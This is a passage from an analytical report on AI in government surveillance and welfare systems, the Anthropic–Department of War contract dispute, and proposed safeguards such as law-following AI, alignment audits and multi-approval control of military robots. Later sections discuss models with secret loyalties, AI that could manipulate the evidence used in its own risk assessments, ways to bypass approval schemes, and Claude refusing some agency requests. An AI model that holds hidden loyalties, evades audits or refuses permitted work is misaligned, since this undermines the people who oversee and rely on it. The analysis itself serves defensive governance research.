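Police could also use the network against someone who challenges them. Torpey (2026), in *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him*, reports a lawsuit alleging that deputies tracked a man for months while he was suing their sheriff. No court has yet tested the claim. If it is true, officials used the cameras to retaliate against someone who was trying to hold them to account in court.

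A fragmented system escapes review even when nobody blocks it. The company can say that police departments make the rules, a department can audit its own officers but not the thousands elsewhere who search its cameras, and a judge can rule only on the case before the court. Institutional defence fails at the stages of deciding and acting, even when logs and victims have already exposed the abuse.

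Fragmentation has some advantages for the public, which the study covers in less detail. A town can leave the network without anyone's permission, and journalists can request logs from agencies that have to release them. Nobody in Xinjiang could withdraw a district from IJOP. But leaving the network protects drivers only on the town's own roads, so residents still pass other towns' cameras on the way to work.

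### Merging data across agencies

Five of the six systems became more powerful by connecting to other databases or military systems. Sfera helps police find people at protests using data from public services, local government and passport files, which people supplied for other purposes. The data may be accurate and lawfully collected, but the danger comes from using it in a way that nobody considered when deciding what to collect.

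In the United States, local police records have reached a federal border agency. A 2023 Illinois law forbids operators of licence plate readers from sharing data to enforce immigration or abortion laws. In 2025, police from outside the state allegedly used data from Flock, a camera company, to look for a woman who had recently had an abortion, and the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, ordered an audit. The audit found that Flock had let US Customs and Border Protection use Illinois data in a pilot programme. *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (Adams, 2025) reports that Giannoulias considered this a direct violation of the law. Flock disputed his legal conclusion, but its chief executive, Garrett Langley, conceded that the company hadn't created separate permissions to keep federal users within local rules.

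The audit led Flock to pause its federal pilots and the city of Evanston to switch off its cameras and begin cancelling its contract. But the law set no specific penalty for improper sharing. Its other safeguard was a written promise from every out-of-state agency not to use the data for the forbidden purposes. Fourteen Illinois police departments that published their sharing lists gave access to 551 agencies outside the state. Even if each agency independently had a 99% chance of keeping its promise for a year, the chance that all of them would keep it would be about 0.4%. This is another weakest-link problem, because a single agency can misuse the data and the defenders can't see most of the agencies involved.

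Federal access has since become less direct. Flock said in January 2026 that it did not work with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or any other part of the Department of Homeland Security. By August, ICE had cooperation agreements with state and local police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, which Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026) describes as a lawful way around the company's ban. San Diego police stopped sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies in 2025, after California's attorney general warned that doing so was probably illegal. Months later, reporters found that local police could search the cameras of shops, car dealers and residents' associations without the limits that apply to public cameras. KPBS's *Local ACLU Foundation sues city of San Diego, police department* (2026) reports on a lawsuit filed in September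 2026 to end the city's use of plate readers and have its data deleted.

### Facial recognition vans in the United Kingdom

The British vans received more outside scrutiny than most of the other systems. Researchers at the University of Essex reviewed the Metropolitan Police's early trials in 2019 and found that officers had wide discretion and that procedures varied between deployments. The study cites these findings as evidence of eroded accountability, and adds that Britain relies on a patchwork of recommendations rather than a dedicated law.

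The Metropolitan Police adopted a new live facial recognition policy in September 2024, and two claimants challenged it in court. One was Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the system had mistaken for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him in central London and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. The High Court dismissed the challenge in April 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reports that the court rejected the argument that the policy gave officers unlawfully broad discretion over when, where and against whom to use the technology.

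The ruling weakens the study's criticism as applied to London today, but not as applied to the 2019 trials. The ruling also covers only one of the 13 forces that use the vans. The judges were asked whether the written policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. A policy can pass that test even if officers ignore it. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

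### Why Amsterdam could stop SlimmeCheck

SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six that officials are known to have formally withdrawn. Amsterdam's welfare department built it to find applications that deserved a fraud investigation. In tests, the developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens or had non-Western nationalities. The city ran a pilot and several bias audits, then abandoned the system. Sania, Ziosi and Barez report that officials cited data showing that SlimmeCheck performed worse than the existing process.

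It is tempting to credit whichever of the city's precautions seems most sensible, but most of them also appear in systems that nobody stopped.

| Feature of SlimmeCheck | Other systems that shared it |
|---|---|
| A public body developed it in-house | Lavender |
| Officials did not justify it mainly as policing or security | Sfera |
| It had a pilot with published results | Facial recognition vans, Sfera |
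| Outside evaluators tested it | Facial recognition vans |
| Detailed information about the model is public | None |
| Officials cited evidence that the existing process was better | None |

The features in the last two rows are the best candidates for explaining why the city withdrew SlimmeCheck. Because the city could compare the system with the process it was meant to replace, a poor result gave officials a clear reason to stop. The study suggests that setting success criteria before a pilot also lets decision-makers back out without losing face. They can say the system failed its test rather than admit they should never have ordered it. But we can't tell from one withdrawn system which feature mattered, or whether the city needed all six.

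Amsterdam also risked little by stopping its software, because caseworkers could continue as before and no official's hold on power depended on it. The city stopped a tool that worked badly, but a tool that works well for a harmful purpose is harder to stop because it would pass the same test. If Moscow's police had compared Sfera with plain-clothes officers at finding protesters, they would probably have had a good reason to keep it. A performance test protects the public only if somebody outside the agency helps choose what counts as success.

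### Limits of comparing six systems

The researchers expected the features they were looking for to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern. They studied only one system per country, so they had little chance of detecting such a pattern. Any difference between Lavender and SlimmeCheck could come from the countries or from the systems' uses, since Lavender selects military targets and SlimmeCheck selects welfare files.

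Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, notes that the study records information control and anticipatory repression only in the Chinese and Russian systems, and symbolic safeguards only in the American and Israeli ones. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because a practice that appeared in two of the six systems at random would have a 1 in 15 chance of being in exactly the two autocracies. The pattern may also reflect gaps in the researchers' information. They can recognise a symbolic safeguard only if they know what it is and how people use it, and they had much less information about this in China and Russia. The pattern also depends on classification, since the study's definition of information control includes invasive surveillance and the Flock network could arguably have counted.

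A more serious gap is the lack of well-governed systems for comparison. Sania, Ziosi and Barez looked for features that enable abuse and left the study of features that prevent it to later research. Vague search logs, for example, may be just as common in police departments where nobody misuses the data. If so, vague logs would make abuse harder to prove but wouldn't predict where it happens. Requiring public documents also skews the selection, because it excludes harmful systems that are completely secret.

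Putting the six systems in one table can make them look more alike than they are. The researchers classify the safeguards on both Lavender and Flock as symbolic, but a failure of Lavender can kill somebody, while a failure of Flock usually exposes where somebody has driven. SlimmeCheck never got beyond a pilot. The researchers acknowledge these differences and say they compare only how the systems were designed and used. Their results therefore can't rank countries or show how much harm weak oversight causes. The finding about fragmented systems has the weakest support because it depends almost entirely on Flock.

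Comparing American states is fairer, because many use the same cameras under different rules. According to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions*, 27 states had laws on plate readers by September 2026. That month Missouri's governor ordered police to state a legitimate purpose for each search and to audit their searches monthly (Lartey, 2026, *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*). Researchers could compare Missouri with a neighbouring state that has no such rule by having independent reviewers check the same number of randomly chosen searches in each state against the case files. This would be better than counting recorded misuse, which may rise in Missouri at first because monthly audits will find misuse that nobody was looking for.

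## Political pressure on regulators, watchdogs and suppliers

Missouri's new rules on license plate searches will protect drivers only if the people who audit the searches can report what they find without being punished for it. An auditor whose job depends on a police chief has a reason not to look closely. Suppliers can face similar pressure when they refuse to let a government use their AI for some purpose, because that government can also regulate and prosecute them.

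Evidence about political pressure on regulators, watchdogs and suppliers can show that someone punished or threatened them, that they became less able to prevent abuse, or that someone using AI exploited this weakness. For example, an inspector's dismissal is enough to show pressure. If the inspector's office then opened fewer investigations, that could show that oversight had weakened. To show exploitation, researchers would need to find an abuse involving AI that the inspector would probably have stopped.

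### How pressure reaches a defender

Dismissal is the quickest way to apply political pressure, and it can also affect people who keep their jobs. Suppose that each of ten inspectors has a 50% chance of opening an investigation that would embarrass the president. He replaces one with a loyalist who will never open one, and the other nine become more cautious, so their chance falls to 30%. On average, the replacement prevents 0.5 investigations and the other inspectors' caution prevents 1.8. A court may later rule that the dismissal was unlawful, but it can't recover evidence that nobody collected in the meantime. Mexico's judicial elections show that a government can also lawfully and openly change who holds such posts.

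Budget cuts are harder to identify as retaliation, because governments cut spending for many reasons. A watchdog can also fall behind without a cut. If an audit office could once review every federal AI system, the 70% rise in disclosed uses by April 2026 would reduce its coverage to 59% on an unchanged budget. Halving its staff as well would reduce that to 29%.

Governments put pressure on companies mainly through contracts and law. They can cancel a company's contracts, bar it from future ones or threaten it with prosecution.

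Campaign money puts pressure on the legislators who write the rules, and that pressure usually comes from companies. Spending records show who paid and how much, but the share of a donor's candidates who win is weak evidence of what the money achieved. If a fund supports 20 candidates who each already had a 90% chance of winning, about 18 will win even if the money changes nothing. The larger effect may be on legislators who drop a bill to avoid hostile advertisements. Abandoned bills and changed votes would be better evidence of that effect than election results.

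### Two limits in Anthropic's contracts

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, left an unusually full record of pressure through contracts and law. Anthropic sued, so the government had to produce its files, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes their contents.

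US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The defence department's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had only the contract to enforce these limits. It couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't change the model or shut it down once the department had installed it. Anthropic would therefore have learned of a violation only if somebody inside the government had reported it.

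The department didn't object to the limits at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an equivalent clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI had made possible. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain a thousand separate records about somebody and then have AI combine them into a detailed account of his life. Forethought's scenario of AI engineers trained to follow any legal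 instruction raises the same problem.

### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the district court's order, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

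Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

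Some agencies began to comply the same day. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after the announcement, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the sanctions, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing for relief, but the government offered no evidence against these figures.

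The government's lawyers later described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal briefing for contractors, they accepted that military contractors could use Claude in work for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing software for a national security system. By then, Anthropic's customers had reacted to the broader ban.

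A government threat that goes beyond the law can still influence other suppliers. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year from a disputed contract and $1 billion a year from firms that also supply the military. If refusing the government's terms costs the company only the contract, it loses $50 million. If there is also a 10% chance that the government will frighten away all those firms for a year, the expected cost of refusing rises to $150 million.

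### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions challenged in her court on 26 March, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. She ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She left the department free to choose another supplier, and rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

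The other case concerned a designation under the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the military's need for AI during an active conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". That comparison leaves out the people the two contract limits might have protected.

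On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the judges found Lin's reading of the other law didn't apply to this case, but did not reject it. The rulings still differ on several points that matter to anyone thinking of refusing a government.

| Question | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
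|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have hostile intentions? | Yes | No |
| What prompted the sanctions? | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Did the department's procedural failures matter? | Yes | No, they were harmless |
| Outcome | Permanent injunction against the sanctions | Designation remains in force |

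The judges also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals court took the refusals as support for the department's fear that Claude might not cooperate during an operation, when lives could depend on it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court required only a reasonable determination and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA also requires malicious intent.

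Using two laws gave the government an advantage because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes, the government had to win only once to create risks for everyone using Anthropic's models. If two sanctions each had an independent 50% chance of surviving in court, at least one would survive 75% of the time. The real chances weren't independent, since both cases rested on the same events, but a supplier still has to defeat every legal basis that could by itself support a sanction excluding it.

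On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He relied on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but these are weak evidence because they were chosen for their outcome.

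Lin's injunction and the FASCSA designation both remain in force. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products from their work for the department only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that, after the ruling, the government could use FASCSA against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs, although the law is traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers.

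### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

Anthropic's supporters can argue that a supplier is well placed to limit a government's use of AI. It knows the model's failures better than most customers do, and it can refuse before anyone is harmed. It is also outside the chain of command, so a minister can't simply order it to comply or replace it with a subordinate. If software takes over the work of officials who might have refused an unlawful order, the supplier's terms may preserve a small part of the protection those officials provided. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that a government dissatisfied with a model could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

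The objection to suppliers limiting military use is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote in an April post that military control belongs to the government, "not a tech company" (quoted in CGTN, 2026). Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. A company's limits might also prevent a defensive weapon from working, or serve its commercial interests in the name of ethics.

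Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department should call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. A commander facing an incoming attack might then have to wait for an executive to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage terms, and the call would have relaxed those terms. But requiring a call does give the company a say during an operation, so the objection is reasonable even if Michael's memorandum overstated it.

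A company's refusal gives it more power when the government can't buy elsewhere. Suppose each supplier has an independent 50% chance of refusing a given use. A government with one possible supplier finds it willing half the time, while a government with five finds at least one willing supplier 97% of the time. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. Anthropic's refusal was therefore far from a veto over the armed forces, but it could also do little by itself to stop the uses Anthropic opposed. If one company's AI were much better than everyone else's, that company's refusal would protect the public more, but it would also give the company's leaders more power over an elected government.

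Anthropic's refusal made the disagreement public. Legislators and voters learned that the department wanted a contract without these two prohibitions, which they might never have found out if the company had quietly agreed. This helped them notice a possible problem, the earliest step of institutional defence, even though Anthropic couldn't see how the department was using Claude.

The objection gives the government a good reason to change suppliers. It also partly supports keeping Claude out of contractors' military systems, since a commander who can't rely on a model can't rely on it through a contractor either. But it doesn't justify telling those contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic, or punishing the company for making the argument in public.

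### Did the pressure weaken the limits?

The dispute clearly shows political pressure on a supplier. The two courts disagree about whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech or for refusing a contract term. That difference matters a great deal under the First Amendment but less for defending institutions, because in either case the government heavily penalised a company that wouldn't remove two limits.

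The evidence that the limits became weaker is mixed. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, but they do not cover the department's use of other companies' models. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its contracts with the department do not allow use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its role is to help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". If OpenAI's account is accurate, it obtained limits similar to those that led to Anthropic's blacklisting, so the pressure did not remove such terms from the market.

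How well OpenAI's limits work would depend on their exact wording and who checks compliance. In February Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement with the department was "safety theater", according to an article that Lin's order describes. He said this about a competitor on the day he lost the government's business, a little over four months before OpenAI published its principles.

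Some evidence suggests that the sanctions frightened others. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, as did retired senior officers and 149 former judges, according to Clearinghouse. Court records don't show how many people stayed silent out of fear.

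The litigation concerned what the contract should permit. It did not establish that anybody exploited the situation, or that the department had used AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. A later abuse would support Anthropic's warning, but investigators would still have to show that the missing contract terms would have prevented it.

The government also continued to want Anthropic's help while it was punishing the company. In April, weeks after calling Anthropic a threat, officials were discussing how agencies might use Claude Mythos Preview, and news reports said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to deploy it. Lin took this as evidence that the stated fear of sabotage wasn't genuine.

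### When watchdogs depend on the companies they watch

Regulators depend on AI companies partly because the companies have the models, the test results and the records of use. Services Australia, for example, learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI chose to tell it. A regulator can't rely on a company to report a breach when the company expects to be punished for reporting it.

Voluntary testing creates a similar problem. An executive order of June 2026 lets US agencies examine new models before release, but Broadband Breakfast describes the testing, which the NSA runs, as voluntary. Suppose a company is developing ten models, one of which is dangerous, and regulators can test five. If the regulators choose at random, they have a 50% chance of testing the dangerous one. If the company chooses and already suspects which model is dangerous, that chance may fall to zero. Companies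 may also stop volunteering models to a regulator that criticises them harshly.

Government staff who understand advanced AI can often earn more in the industry, and those who move take their knowledge of government with them. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's work on national security strategy, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. Such moves can help a company understand public duties, but officials who hope for a job with a company may be reluctant to confront it. Nothing suggests that Zier favoured OpenAI while in government.

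A regulator can need a company's cooperation and still act against it. OpenAI has supported federal testing, and in October 2026 it told California's governor that it backed annual independent audits. The next month, the state's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices. OpenAI called the suit unfair. Whatever the outcome, the attorney general was evidently still willing to challenge the company, which is hard to reconcile with regulatory capture.

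Governments also take advice from people with a business interest in their decisions. In September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel that will recommend how the US should maintain its military advantage. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models that compete with Claude, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril. They work under Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic. Three watchdog groups have sued, alleging that the panel breaks a law requiring advisory committees to hold public meetings, release records and have balanced membership.

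On 23 November a federal judge called the panel's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered everyone involved to preserve their records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*. She has not decided whether the panel is unlawful. MITRE, the non-profit corporation that runs the project, says taking part gives companies no advantage in winning contracts. The case shows that the panel's advice had little oversight, but not yet that the advice favoured anyone.

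Congress depends on contractors for information too. Late in 2026 Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and to coordinate with it on the request, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. Coordination could prevent contractors from disclosing secrets by mistake. It also lets the executive branch learn what legislators are investigating before the legislators get an answer. A contractor that has seen what happened to Anthropic may be more cautious about volunteering information. So far, this is evidence of possible pressure. Showing that congressional oversight had weakened would require evidence that contractors withheld or altered answers.

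Buying a system can make a government dependent for longer than taking advice about it. In November 2026 Poland agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for Maven, software from the US company Palantir that helps armed forces analyse a battlefield and identify targets. Poland's defence minister said that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces, and that no European provider could match the product. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about the company, argues that the location of the servers doesn't settle who writes and updates the software, or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave after three years. An inspector who found a serious fault in such a system might have the legal power to switch it off, but a government with no replacement would have a strong reason to overrule that decision.

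## Proposed limits built into AI systems and their chains of command

Lawyers and AI researchers have proposed AI systems that refuse unlawful orders from anyone, or that need several people's approval before they act. A minister who can overrule an inspector who wants to switch off a system would find it harder to misuse one with either limit. The main purpose of these limits is to restore the protection that the public loses when software replaces officials and soldiers who might have refused unlawful orders. Supporters of the proposals rely more on arguments and analogies than on test results.

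### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should serve their superiors only within the law. It calls an agent that is loyal but indifferent to the law an *AI henchman*. Such an agent resembles American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man," who sees the law only as a set of penalties to avoid. The law deters a henchman even less, because courts can punish its superior but not the agent itself.

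O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his sight and who insults a guard. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. Under US law he could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and forged the note, he couldn't sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person. The staff would have acted on a note they believed, and in states where the government itself is immune, nobody would have to compensate him. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, and to bar an agent from such posts unless its developer can show that it follows the law rigorously.

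O'Keefe and colleagues argue that programmers no longer need to translate a few legal rules into code, the approach earlier writers imagined. Current models can read statutes and judgments and look up changes in the law, and they could consult a lawyer in hard cases. To enforce the requirement, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could annul orders that came from a henchman, government agents could refuse to deal with agents that lack proof of good conduct, and the government could run its agents only on chips that reject uncertified agents.

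An agent that knows the law must also recognise what it is being asked to do, and the models in Hall's hardest tests rarely questioned the purpose of the code they worked on. The law also has gaps, and may not cover the secret loyalties that Forethought describes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that legal concepts such as intent don't transfer easily to software. Law-following AI would therefore protect best against openly illegal orders, such as President Yoon's order to blockade the National Assembly. It would not have stopped Mexico's judicial reform, which the legislature passed.

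### Who decides what the law means

When lawyers disagree about whether an order is lawful, a law-following agent needs a way to choose between their views. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach a conclusion that no court would accept and act on it in thousands of offices. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which leaves the decision with human judges. However, many rules that bind a government never come before a court. The agent would also have to ignore some accurate predictions. For example, it shouldn't conclude that an order is lawful because it expects the president to pardon everyone involved.

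A harder problem is that US presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through lawyers at the Justice Department. If AI agents must accept these interpretations, a president can remove the safeguard by finding a lawyer who will approve the order. If agents may reject them, Congress may intrude on the president's constitutional authority by requiring such agents. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open, although the protection depends heavily on the answer.

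Deferring to judges also concentrates power. If one trial judge could change how every government agent read a law, anyone who wanted a different reading would put pressure on that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. Suppose 10% of judges would accept a far-fetched reading. A government that could choose its court would look for one of those judges, but a majority of a random panel would accept the reading only about 3% of the time.

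O'Keefe and colleagues think the most significant objection may be that testing agents before deployment would slow the government's adoption of AI. They also doubt that agents should obey every law perfectly, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. More than forty scholars discussed the idea in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not claim that they reached a consensus.

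### Rules that developers write

AI companies can set limits without waiting for a legislature. They write documents that describe how a model should behave, often called *model specs*, and train the model to follow them. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Forethought recommends that model specs forbid helping with a coup, inserting a secret loyalty or getting around the company's security, whether or not the law forbids these things. It also wants companies to record how people use their models and review the records later, because a single session of lobbying advice or searching for software flaws can look innocent, and a plot may become visible only across many sessions.

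These rules offer little protection if the company's leaders can use a version of the model without them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends that companies apply controls to every insider, "up to and including the company’s CEO", if their AI can automate research. Anthropic presents this as advice for the whole industry and doesn't promise to meet it alone. For its own part, it plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. In May 2025, it explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered, because it judged that the risks from its models at the time didn't warrant protection against them.

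The records would improve oversight inside the company, but only if somebody who doesn't depend on the chief executive reads them. Under its policy, Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. That could help an engineer who receives a suspicious order, though it helps less once AI has replaced the engineers.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

Because a secretly loyal model could pass ordinary tests, Forethought recommends *alignment audits*, in which independent specialists look for hidden objectives in the model's internal workings, training data and training code. Giving a model a sophisticated secret loyalty may require unusual training methods, which would be easier to spot in the training data and code than in the model's answers. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, its own staff could do the deeper inspection, but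 they may work for the person who inserted the loyalty.

Companies can also make it harder to insert a secret loyalty into a model by having different teams control different stages of development and several people review each code change. A digital fingerprint of the finished model will reveal any later tampering, but not a loyalty inserted before the company took the fingerprint.

Auditors may get several chances to find a hidden loyalty if each generation of models passes it to the next. If each audit had an independent 30% chance of finding the loyalty, audits of five generations would have an 83% chance of finding it at least once. If every generation hid it in the same way, the chance might stay close to 30%. Auditors' tools may also be unreliable. Anthropic warns that AI may eventually do much of the research behind its own risk assessments, and could then manipulate the evidence.

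Forethought gives no detection rates and calls for more research. It proposes that a team of testers try to insert a loyalty under realistic conditions to see whether the company's auditors find it, which could provide those rates. Giving auditors full access also adds risk, because each one who sees the code and the model could leak them.

### Three approvals out of five

Forethought's proposals for military AI most directly address political vulnerability, because they don't depend on one officer's courage. Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers in the normal hierarchy, or need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them.

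Suppose three out of five officials must approve sending more than 500 armed robots into the streets. Each independent official has a 20% chance of approving an unlawful deployment, perhaps because he believes a false report of an uprising. Officials controlled by the head of state always approve. The last column adds a judge who independently blocks 80% of unlawful deployments.

| Officials the head of state controls | Chance that an unlawful order gets three approvals | Chance with a judicial veto |
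|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 1% |
| 1 | 18% | 4% |
| 2 | 49% | 10% |
| 3 | 100% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 20% |

If the head of state can appoint and dismiss four of the five officials, he can get the three approvals the rule requires even if the fifth official and one of the four refuse. The same four could also refuse to send robots to protect the legislature from his supporters. The judge is then the only remaining protection, unless the head of state can choose the judge too.

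Dividing the appointments helps less than it might seem. If the head of state appoints two officials, the legislature two and the courts one, an unlawful order still has a 49% chance, because the head of state needs only one approval beyond those of his own appointees. Requiring four approvals would cut this to 10%, but lawful orders would also fail more often. If each official has a 90% chance of answering in time during an emergency, a lawful order gets at least three approvals 99% of the time, at least four 92% of the time, and all five only 59% of the time. A country could reduce this problem by applying the rule only to large deployments on its own territory, so that shooting down a missile, for example, would not require a judge's approval.

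A commander could also evade a threshold of 500 robots by sending several groups of 499, so the system would have to count the total. The limit on what one person can command depends on how small a force could succeed. If Davidson's figure of 10% is right, two conspirators would be enough under a limit of 5% per person, but it would take ten under a limit of 1%.

The robots would also have to check the approvals themselves, for example by verifying the officials' digital signatures. Anyone who could replace the robots' software or issue false signatures could bypass all five officials and the judge, so control over the software and the signatures needs to be divided as well.

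No armed force has yet tested such a system against a real attempt to seize power with robots. The closest evidence comes from human institutions, as when officers and lawmakers resisted martial law in Seoul.

### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent companies, so that a secret loyalty built into one company's AI can't spread through the whole force. Whether this helps depends on how much of the force a plotter needs.

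Suppose that each supplier has an independent 5% chance of selling disloyal AI. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that the whole force is disloyal. With four suppliers that each provide a quarter of the robots, the chance that at least two are disloyal is 1.4%, and those two might not serve the same person. If a plotter needs half the force, four suppliers are therefore much safer than one. But if he needs only 10%, any one of the four is enough, and the chance that at least one is disloyal is 19%, so having more suppliers would make a coup easier.

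Davidson's version, in which one company's AI controls a robot and another's can shut it down, avoids this problem because a plotter has to compromise both. With the same numbers, the chance of doing so is 0.25% for any given pair. The design also lets a disloyal or hacked supplier disable robots that work properly, so an armed force would risk losing them when it needs them.

Shared components can defeat either arrangement. Two suppliers may build on the same AI model, train on the same data or install updates through the same contractor. If a shared component has a 2% chance of being disloyal, the chance that both halves of the pair fail rises from 0.25% to about 2.2%. The same danger arises if every supplier uses one company's AI to write its software. A procurement office would therefore need to know what each product contains and which tools its makers used, as well as who supplies it.

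Buying several systems also means paying for separate testing, training and maintenance. Only a few companies may be able to meet military requirements, and a government can narrow the choice further by excluding a supplier, as the United States did with Anthropic.

### Sharing capabilities

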